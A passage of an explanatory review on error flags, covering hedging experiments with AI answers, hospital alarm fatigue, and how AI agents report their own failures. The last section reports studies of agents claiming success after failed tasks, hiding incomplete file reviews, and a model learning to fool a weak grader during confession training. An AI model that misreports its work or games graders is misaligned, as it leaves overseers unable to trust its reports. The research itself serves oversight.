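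The car experiment can still give a rough idea of how much vigilance people could lose before marks stopped helping. If people detect 26% of errors without marks and 55% of errors with a red mark, then by the break-even formula, marks with a recall above about 47% could not lower total detection, even if people missed every unmarked error. This threshold is low because people find few errors unaided. With a recall of 25%, detection of unflagged errors would have to fall from 26% to about 16% to cancel the benefit.

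### What hedges do to the answers without them

The best evidence on unflagged errors comes from an experiment with verbal hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. They could also follow its links or search the internet themselves.

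One of these groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers picked the hedged answers at random, so answers without a hedge were as likely to be wrong as those with one.

The table shows how often people gave the right final answer and how often they said they had based it on their own internet search.

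| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right | Used own internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 78% | 93% |
| AI without any hedges | 33% | 89% | 19% |
| First-person hedges: hedged answers | 52% | 89% | 34% |
| First-person hedges: other answers | 44% | 92% | 23% |
| Impersonal hedges: hedged answers | 48% | 83% | 27% |
| Impersonal hedges: other answers | 33% | 95% | 19% |

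People who saw impersonal hedges caught as many unhedged errors as people who never saw a hedge, and people who saw first-person hedges caught more. Both groups also searched the internet about unhedged answers at least as often as people who saw no hedges. Over a third of the total gain from first-person hedges came from unhedged wrong answers.

People who saw impersonal hedges did agree with slightly more of the unhedged answers, 85% compared with 81% in the group without hedges. But the table shows that the extra agreement was with correct answers.

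Kim and colleagues did not test whether people who saw some hedged answers treated the unhedged ones differently from people who saw no hedges at all. Each person also saw only about two unhedged wrong answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. In the first headline study by Pennycook and colleagues, tags raised belief in untagged headlines a third as much as they lowered belief in tagged ones. At the same ratio, people in Kim and colleagues' experiment would detect unhedged errors five or six percentage points less often. The experiment's results are evidence against a large loss of vigilance, but they don't rule out a loss of that size.

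They also provide little evidence about precise flags. Half of the hedged answers were wrong, a precision of 50%. In the digit experiment, even 75% precision was too low to make people rely on the green cues, so these hedges would probably not make people trust the unhedged answers. A system whose hedged answers were nearly always wrong might have a different effect.

General suspicion may explain why first-person hedges helped with unhedged errors too. People who saw them rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for the group without hedges. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect. Frequent false alarms seemed to make the student pilots suspicious in a similar way.

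Individual participants did find a missing hedge reassuring. One wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." How people read a missing hedge may depend on why they think the system hedges. More than half of those who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought it hedged to avoid liability, or because it was not supposed to give medical advice without a caveat. Someone who thinks hedges are legal caution has no reason to believe an answer more when it has no hedge.

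### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted this design to compare uncertainty marks at different levels of detail. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which was again wrong on four of them. One group saw no marks. A second saw a bar showing a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

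| | No marks | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading uncertain words in red increased participants' agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. This may be because shading a few words makes the others look as if someone had checked them. The experiment can't confirm this, because Villavicencio and colleagues scored each answer as a whole and did not distinguish errors in shaded words from errors in unshaded ones. Participants could also adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded, so they did not all see the same shading.

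The diagram of reasoning steps had no effect on agreement but reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The drop in searching may not be a loss of vigilance, because they searched for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. Without marks, searching did not differ significantly between the two, so most of the searches they skipped were probably on correct answers, where a search had little to add.

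None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores were often overconfident and the questions too hard. Several participants noticed that the stated certainty did not always match the quality of the answer, so the marks may have been too unreliable to help.

The three displays differed in content as well as granularity. The diagram gave people arguments to read, and arguments can change trust by themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this with people who had no way to check an answer. A model's reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation written afterwards could each make wrong answers harder to detect. Explanations that gave points both for and against the answer produced the least false trust. They also avoid the problem of a missing flag, because every answer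 comes with some criticism.

### Whether more trust was warranted

Do and colleagues asked 208 IBM employees, 104 in each of two experiments, to rate ways of marking an AI answer. Participants saw a question, an answer that contained errors, and a source text that they could assume was correct. They rated the answer first without marks, then with six kinds of marks. The marks coloured everything from red to green, coloured only the low-scoring parts, or added numerical scores, and they applied to either whole phrases or single terms.

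Colouring every phrase raised trust in the system from 2.6 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. It also raised ratings of how easy the answer seemed to check from 4.3 to 4.7 in the first experiment, but the rise from 4.8 to 5.0 in the second was not statistically significant. Colouring single terms made checking seem easier in the first experiment but harder in the second, where the answers contained more coloured terms.

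Some extra trust was reasonable, because about half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong, and a system that marks the errors is more useful than one that doesn't. Average trust also stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

But the marks were designed to cover the errors, which made them much better than those of a real system. In the first experiment, the researchers knew where the errors were and set the scores by hand. In the second, they put errors into a correct answer and scored each part by its similarity to the original. A developer who used the same colours in a system that marks only 60% of its errors might gain the same trust without deserving it. Do and colleagues also measured how easy checking seemed to participants, but did not count how many errors they found.

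Trust rose among the 178 of 208 people who had rated the unmarked answer as inaccurate, and fell among the 30 who had thought it was accurate. Do and colleagues see this as a sign that marks bring trust closer to the right level. Part of the change may be regression to the mean, since people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate one later.

The car experiment offers some support for their interpretation. Its participants had no source text beside the answer. They rated the tool's reliability at 4.1 out of 5 without colours, and adding colours did not raise that rating. Marks may increase trust mainly among people who already know that the output contains errors.

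Both experiments also compared a green mark with no mark, which the alarm experiments had not done. In the car experiment, people who saw green marks chose correctly in task 3 about as often as those who saw only red marks (58% and 53%). In Do and colleagues' experiments, trust was similar whether the software coloured every phrase or only the doubtful ones. Neither result shows whether a green mark makes an error harder to find than no mark does, because testing that would require green marks on wrong statements.

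### Highlights in translations and program code

When people edit AI output instead of accepting or rejecting it, their edits show what they changed inside and outside the marked passages. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used such edits to study 42 professional post-editors, who correct machine translations. The study compared four kinds of highlights on possible errors, which came from people, software trained to find translation errors, or uncertainty estimates.

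Human-made and automated highlights differed only modestly in their effects. The subject of the text, the language and the editor's speed mattered more. If the human-made highlights were more accurate, this suggests that better flags do not necessarily change professional work very much. One reason may be that post-editors have to compare every sentence with the original, so they read the unmarked words too. The study is less reassuring about reviewers of AI-written reports, who can skip the unmarked pages.

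*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, 2023) tested highlights with 30 programmers who used an AI code-completion tool. The tool highlighted nothing, the tokens with the lowest probability, or the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit. Spatharioti and colleagues, who based their colours on this work, report that highlighting likely edits was more effective than highlighting low-probability tokens.

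Do and colleagues add that highlights led to more focused edits. Programmers may have stopped wasting time on correct code, or they may have stopped correcting faults outside the highlights. To find out which, a researcher would need to compare how many faults remained in the same unmarked code with and without highlights elsewhere.

If edit predictions are based on programmers' past changes, they will tend to miss the faults that programmers usually overlook. The highlights would then mark errors that people mostly find anyway, so even a small loss of vigilance could cancel their benefit.

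AI comments on code similarly draw attention to some lines and leave others unmarked. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two AI review tools at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One tool showed its review at the start, and the other answered developers' questions. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They also worried about false flags. Their preference is only weak evidence that they found more faults with the first tool, since preference did not reliably match performance in Gadala and colleagues' spelling experiment.

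*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) comes closer to the necessary design. The researchers planted faults in program code and tracked reviewers' eye movements. They labelled certain segments as the work of a fictional AI tool, varying which reviewers saw the label on a given segment. Reviewers spent more time on labelled code but did not scrutinize it more closely. The label identified only the code's supposed source, so the study is not evidence about flags for doubtful output. But the same method, with a warning in place of the label, could show whether reviewers miss more faults in segments without a warning.

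### Too few answers to learn from

People in the alarm experiments often had dozens of trials, with feedback, to learn how good the alarm was. The experiments with language models were much shorter. Participants in the car experiment had three tasks, and red marks appeared mainly in the last. Kim and Villavicencio's participants each saw eight answers and spent a little over 20 minutes on the study. Do's participants rated the same answer seven times.

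Participants saw too few cases to learn how often flagged text was wrong, let alone what share of the errors was flagged. The results therefore mostly reflect what people already expected of AI. Someone who works with the same system for months may learn that its flags are nearly always right, and only then start to trust the unflagged text. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

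The experiments on cars, medical questions and IBM employees also did not vary precision or recall while keeping the answers the same. Vasconcelos and colleagues and Sarti and colleagues each compared marks from different sources, which probably differed in accuracy, but neither study set precision at several levels. Kim and colleagues cite one experiment that did vary the accuracy of confidence signals, a study of music recommendations by Radensky and colleagues. Accurate signals raised trust the most and did not encourage overreliance.

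Even clear information about errors may change behavior only slowly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten diagrams made by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants saw every result and a summary at the end. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

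| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Expected winnings at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column assumes that the tool succeeds as often as it did in the demonstration. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why they bid less. But their bids fell by only 6 cents as the error rate rose from 10% to 50%, while expected winnings fell by 20 cents. A reviewer of partly flagged text has much less information to learn from than these participants had.

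### People with more vigilance to lose

The question-answering experiments mostly tested people who found few errors even without marks. They avoided the AI's wrong answer 26% of the time in the car experiment, 33% in Kim and colleagues' study and 48% in Villavicencio and colleagues' study. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where the researchers chose hard questions, the figure was 22% when the answer came without sources or an explanation. Participants also spent less time on the wrong answers than on the right ones, probably because the wrong ones seemed more plausible.

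Specialists may be better at noticing errors even without marks. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience judged an AI's ratings of educational videos, with no ratings marked as doubtful. The researchers had planted 26 errors in the ratings and warned the participants only that the AI could be wrong. Given one planted error and one correct rating, the participants would have agreed less with the error about 77% of the time. They had rated every video themselves before seeing the AI's ratings, which probably helped them notice the errors.

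This difference limits how far Kim and colleagues' reassuring result applies. In the spelling and mammogram studies, an imperfect aid most harmed the people who were best at finding errors unaided. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer from their own knowledge, so their participants had little expertise to disregard when a hedge was missing. A reviewer who knows the subject might notice a wrong date but leave it uncorrected because the AI had not marked it.

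## Observational studies of alarms in intensive care

The experiments with language models were too short for people to learn how good the flags were. Nurses in intensive care work with the same alarms for years, so hospital studies can show how people respond after long experience with flags that are mostly wrong or unimportant. Alarm fatigue is the term for hospital staff becoming less responsive under a heavy load of alarms.

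### What a monitor does and who hears it

A bedside monitor continuously measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds, when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when it has a technical problem such as a loose electrode. Nurses hear the alarm in the room or at a central station. Some hospitals also send alarms to nurses' phones or employ technicians to watch the screens.

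Hospitals have good reason to choose alarm limits that give early warning, because a missed cardiac arrest can kill a patient, while a needless alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time. They also often leave the standard limits in place for patients whom those limits don't suit. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe a patient whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, on a monitor that sounded an alarm above 130. The patient also had a persistent irregular rhythm, which repeatedly set off a separate alarm. The monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

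Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day across all devices in adult intensive care.

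Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most electrode readings, produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure might differ considerably in another month. The table gives the precision of the alarms for each kind of rhythm.

| Alarm | Number | Share that were true |
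|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, abnormal rhythm) | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (abnormal, but at a normal speed) | 4,361 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow, abnormal rhythm) | 1,260 | 3% |

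Even a true alarm may not require a response. Treatment guidelines recommend no drugs for accelerated ventricular rhythm, or for ventricular tachycardia that lasts less than 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening. Hospital researchers therefore often count "nonactionable" alarms, which include both false alarms and true ones that call for no response. A correct AI flag on a trivial error, such as a misspelled street name, is similar to a true but nonactionable alarm.

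### Slower responses after many needless alarms

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, for 210 hours in total. Half the patients were in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. The researchers counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have done. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward. Both figures are well below the 25% precision at which Getty and colleagues' laboratory participants were already slow to respond.

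The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no staff inside.

| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
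| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses generally responded more slowly after many needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but some alarms went unanswered for about an hour. The last row covers only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

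The slow responses look like alarm fatigue, but Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for other explanations. A nurse may respond slowly because she is busy with another child, or because she knows that this child keeps kicking off a sensor.

In 2017 the same group published a larger study that did adjust for such factors, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. The table shows adjusted response times when the nurse was outside the room.

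| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse has less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more |
| Patient is on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min if not |
| An earlier alarm for the patient required action | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if not |
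| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family |

The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference. The link in the 2015 study may therefore have come from workload or what nurses knew about their patients. That doesn't rule out alarm fatigue, because a nurse who has heard thousands of needless alarms over the years may not be much affected by another 50 in one afternoon. New nurses responded faster, which fits this explanation, but they may also have done so because they are less able to judge which alarms can wait. No nurse in either study worked with alarms that were mostly right, so neither study can show how much faster nurses would respond to better alarms.

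The average response to actionable alarms alone took less than a minute, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital takes this as a sign that nurses are good at predicting which alarms matter. Like the air traffic controllers who left many false alerts unanswered, the nurses may have known enough about the situation to ignore alarms that didn't need a response. But the average is based on at most 50 actionable alarms. If the researchers defined actionable alarms as they had in 2015, a fast response could also have made an alarm more likely to count as actionable, because a nurse who arrives early may still find something to treat.

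Staff in Swedish emergency departments showed a similar difference in their responses to serious and minor alarms. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm after 11 seconds and a low-severity one after 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms per hour to slow the response to high-severity alarms by one second, but fewer than five to slow the response to low-severity alarms by the same amount. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour, and at these rates, doubling that load would delay the response to a serious alarm by about a second and to a minor one by about 25 seconds. Participants in the experiments with graded alarms also kept answering the strong alarms and neglected the weak ones. Staff can confirm an alarm without examining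 the patient, so these times may overstate how attentive they were.

### Alarms ignored, switched off or never sounded

Reports of deaths linked to alarms mix several kinds of failure. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, covers 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. It lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no number for it. Staff had inappropriately turned off alarms in 36 events, the alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, alarms were not audible everywhere in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21, with some events having more than one cause. The alert also cites 566 alarm-related deaths in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database between January 2005 and June 2010. Hospitals report most events to the Joint Commission voluntarily,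 and it warns against using its figures to estimate how common each problem is.

*Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) separates the causes more clearly. The table regroups 35 deaths that Pennsylvania hospitals reported between June 2004 and December 2010.

| What went wrong | Deaths |
|---|---|
| An alarm sounded but the response was inadequate | 6 |
| Staff had silenced the alarm | 4 |
| The monitor was not connected to the patient | 14 |
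| Nobody monitored the patient during or around a diagnostic test | 6 |
| The equipment failed or had no alarm | 4 |
| Unknown | 1 |

Only the first row includes people ignoring alarms, and in four of those six cases the nurse was busy with another patient. The Joint Commission describes the clearest example of an ignored alarm. In 2010, a man with a head injury died after his monitor had signalled a rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen. Staff responded after an hour, when another alarm indicated he had stopped breathing.

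Alarm fatigue can lead staff to silence an alarm, after which a quiet monitor no longer indicates that nothing is wrong. In one of Lacker's cases, a nurse had silenced the alarm in the patient's room and was relying on warnings from a technician who had other duties besides watching the screens. In a case in *The Role of POCUS and Monitoring Systems during Emergency Pericardial Effusion*, a study of newborn intensive care, a nurse meant to silence the current alarms but accidentally pressed the neighbouring button, which paused all alarms for three minutes. The baby's heart failed during that time, and staff noticed too late to save him. The study reports that the unit and the manufacturer later shortened the pause to one minute.

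In up to 24 of Lacker's 35 cases, no alarm sounded. A disconnected monitor is silent, just like one attached to a healthy patient. One patient's doctor had ordered heart monitoring, but nobody started it, and staff discovered this only after the patient had collapsed. This resembles the unlabeled headline that no fact-checker had read. The reports don't record whether staff took the silence as a sign that these patients were well, or were too busy to think about them.

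A failure outside intensive care more closely resembles an unflagged error. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* concerns a Philips service that monitors the heart rhythms of patients outside hospital. Software identifies possible problems, technicians review them, and the serious ones go to the patient's doctor. From July 2022 to July 2024, some of the problems that the software had found never reached a technician. According to the FDA's recall database, the cause was a disabled step in the analysis. The agency knows of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the fault.

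A doctor who received a report with nothing alarming in it had no sign that anything was missing and, unlike a nurse, could not look in on the patient. The fault affected two years of recordings. Philips could offer to reprocess the old data because its software had detected the problems, whereas an AI system that does not detect its own mistake leaves no such record.

### Attempts to reduce the number of alarms

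Hospitals can reduce alarms considerably but have rarely measured whether patients do better as a result. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises a 2020 study by Pater and colleagues in a children's heart unit. Over three and a half years, staff took better care of electrodes, adjusted alarm limits and delays, and silenced alarms in patients' rooms while still sending notifications to nurses. Notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care did not change.

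Philips, which makes patient monitors, presents this as evidence that the reduction was safe. The evidence is fairly weak because such emergencies are uncommon and other things in the unit may have changed over three and a half years. Nurses might also have responded better to the remaining alarms but watched less closely between them, with no net effect on emergencies.

Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies from intensive care. Programs that combined several measures generally reduced alarms that required no action, but the studies rarely assessed what happened to patients. In one study, adjusting alarm limits to individual patients increased the total number of alarms. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which alarm-management programs had only a small overall effect on alarm frequency.

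Some programs tried to change how nurses respond:

- Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and a standard training session did not do enough to improve alarm fatigue in one unit.
- In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after training. Nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half without finding the cause.
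- Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Istanbul unit for 15 days. Response times fell by 15% to 23%, for example from 43 to 35 seconds for minor alarms.

The Istanbul result should be treated with caution. In the three comparison units, the average response time to medium-priority alarms was 56.5 seconds both before and after, with an identical spread. Two separate days of observation would hardly ever produce such a match, which casts doubt on the comparison data.

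Raising the threshold for alarms reduces their number but can also remove important ones. Drew and colleagues calculated that if monitors sounded an alarm only after ventricular tachycardia had lasted 10 seconds, 85% of the true alarms for it would disappear, nearly all of them unimportant. Waiting 30 seconds would remove even more, but they considered that too extreme because every episode that lasted so long was an emergency. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes a program that prompts nurses to reconsider a patient's alarm limits, for example after they have silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour. An AI system could adjust its flags in a similar way when a reviewer keeps dismissing them. But if the dismissed flags were correct, the adjustment would hide errors the reviewer was already overlooking.

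Machine learning offers another way to filter alarms. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compared three systems using data from 526 acutely ill patients who received hospital care at home. The first used fixed limits, the second a standard early-warning score, and the third a program trained to detect unusual heart rates, breathing and activity. An alarm counted as useful if it was linked to a change in the patient's care.

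| System | Alarms per 1,000 patient-hours | Precision | Useful alarms per 1,000 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 132 | 7% | 9.6 |
| Machine learning | 32 | 18% | 5.8 |
| Early-warning score | 5 | 25% | 1.2 |

The most precise system produced about an eighth as many useful alarms as the least precise one. Several alarms may concern the same problem, so the most precise system did not necessarily miss seven eighths of the problems. But a nurse who trusted it when it gave no alarm, because its alarms were more often right, would be making the mistake described earlier of judging unflagged items by precision instead of recall. The researchers analysed the alarms afterwards, so the study can't show whether nurses would have done this.

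Staff may not welcome AI alerts. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart and lung intensive care unit, all 14 participants mentioned alarm fatigue when discussing AI. One estimated that 85% of alarms were false but felt "obligated by ethics to check every one of them".

### Watching patients between alarms

None of these studies measured how often staff noticed that a patient was getting worse when no alarm had sounded. Drew and colleagues say they could not count problems the monitors missed. They are confident that the monitors missed no lethal event, since several alarms preceded each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests. But these monitors produced an alarm nearly every minute on average, counting the silent messages, so an alarm would have preceded almost any event.

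Incident reports can't fill the gap, because they mostly record failures. When a nurse on her rounds sees that a patient has turned grey and calls a doctor in time, nobody files a report about an alarm. Lacker's cases include a few in which staff learned of the emergency without a heart alarm, each time too late. In one, a nurse came to deal with a beeping infusion pump and found the patient without a pulse. In another, relatives in a waiting area told staff that the patient had stopped breathing.

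These accidental discoveries point to a difference between nurses and people who review AI output. Nurses return to the same patients throughout a shift, whether or not an alarm sounds, and families and other staff see the patients too. Nurses responded more slowly when family members were present, perhaps because they counted on the family to call for help. A reviewer who skips an unflagged page may never see it again, and perhaps nobody else will read it. Errors on that page also don't become more visible with time, unlike many untreated illnesses.

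Monitors also differ from the AI systems of most concern here. Hospitals set monitors to catch nearly everything and accept many false alarms as a result, whereas a self-flagging AI may have precise flags but miss a large share of its errors. Nurses who rarely see an emergency that triggers no alarm have little chance to learn how far they can trust the absence of an alarm. Hospital studies therefore mainly show how people adapt to imprecise flags, often by using other information to decide which ones to respond to.

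False alarms might even protect patients in one respect, because a nurse who comes to the bedside to check one may notice something the monitor can't measure. Removing false alarms would also remove some of these visits. Bonafide and colleagues' cameras covered every door and window through which staff could see the patient, so researchers could use the same method to count how often nurses checked on patients between alarms, before and after a hospital reduced the false ones. To find out whether fewer visits led to more missed problems, they would also need a record of patients' condition that did not depend on the monitor, such as regular examinations by a separate team.

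## How completely AI systems report their own errors, and how people respond in use

Hospital monitors catch nearly every emergency but give many false alarms. By contrast, AI agents that report on their own work tend to leave out most of their failures, though the problems they do report are usually real.

### Claims of success after failed tasks

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 361 tasks on a desktop computer, in programs such as a web browser and a spreadsheet. It failed 71. In 64 of the failed runs the agent finished by claiming success, and it mentioned an obstacle in only three of those 64 claims. Of the other seven failed runs, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

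The agent's claims of success were true 80.7% of the time, and it succeeded at 80.3% of all tasks, so a claim of success gave the user almost no information.

The reasoning the agent wrote while working was more informative than its final report. The reasoning contained phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" in 59 of the 71 failed runs (83%), compared with 45% of successful runs. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which explains part of the difference. In one run the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that it had finished.

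The same model did better when it had to judge whether a task was possible before starting. After inspecting the files and windows involved, it refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones.

Kumar and colleagues also built an external alarm that monitors runs for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and unexpected screens. At one setting, it caught 42% of failures and went off in about 7% of successful runs. Across all 361 tasks, those rates would give about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 61% of alarms would be correct. About 13% of the runs without an alarm would be failures, compared with 20% of all runs.

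### Incomplete reviews that look complete

An agent can also leave part of a job undone without saying so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review folders of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to explain how they had done the review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

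| Coverage, and what the agent reported | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

Agents disclosed the gap in 152 of the 774 incomplete reviews (about 20%). Claude Opus 5 disclosed 41% of its gaps, and GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, disclosed 4%. Agents opened more files when the researchers required them to share the work with subagents (further copies that each do part of the job), but they failed to disclose the gap in at least 83% of the reviews that were still incomplete.

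Missed defects matter more to the person reading the review than unopened files do. An admission was a good warning of missed defects, because agents that made one had missed 77% of the defects. But reviews with an admission accounted for only 22% of all missed defects, so a reader who searched again only after an admission would not look for the other 78%.

Smyth and colleagues designed the folders to make a thorough review tedious, so agents probably leave fewer gaps in easier work. They also did not count false admissions, where an agent reported a gap even though it had opened everything.

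*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, suggests that false admissions are rare. In 21 final reports the agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished, and the records contradicted none of these. They did contradict nine other reports, all of which claimed completion. With only 21 cases, finding no false admissions would be unsurprising even if the true rate were as high as about 13%. Still, reliable admissions alongside some false claims of completion should worry an overseer most, because if agents' admissions nearly always prove true, she may come to believe their claims of completion too.

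### Training a model to confess

Agents may claim success because training rewards answers that look successful. OpenAI's confession method, introduced at the start of this reference, tries to remove that incentive by rewarding the answer and the admission separately. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
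2. In some training rounds, a further message asks for a confession, in which the model reports how well its answer followed the instructions.
3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never changes the reward for the answer.

If a model cheats and then admits to cheating, it keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that the model can use to turn itself in (*Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, quoted in Willison, 2026).

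The honesty grader often can't determine whether the answer broke an instruction. OpenAI assumes that a true account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to produce than an invented one that would get past the grader. To test this, its researchers trained a model with a weak grader for both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations.

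*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives results that make it possible to estimate precision and recall. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model admitted at least half of its failures in 11 of 12 tests. On five tests for hallucination, where a model makes up facts, the outcomes were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
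|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures give a precision of about 78% and a recall of about 93%. Both are approximate because the figures add up to only 95.3%. If the missing 4.7% were all hallucinations without a confession, recall would be 84%.

That recall is far higher than agents achieve in their ordinary reports, but OpenAI chose tests that would make the model misbehave. The model hallucinated in over 40% of these answers and falsely confessed in about a fifth of the rest. Suppose that in ordinary use it hallucinated in 50 of 1,000 answers and confessed at the same rates. It would then make about 47 correct confessions and 196 false ones, a precision of 19%. Users might soon ignore confessions if four out of five were false, even though less than 1% of answers without one would contain a hallucination.

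Other models confess falsely at very different rates. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers questioned models about faults and tendencies that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, while two Qwen models from Alibaba did so in 0% to 2.5%. Some of the confessions may have been partly true, since ordinary models invent citations.

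A model also can't confess a mistake it can't recognise. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the method with a much smaller model and found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. The confessions stayed honest under instructions that discouraged honesty, unless these were an explicit jailbreak, a prompt written to override the model's training.

### Checkers that read someone else's work

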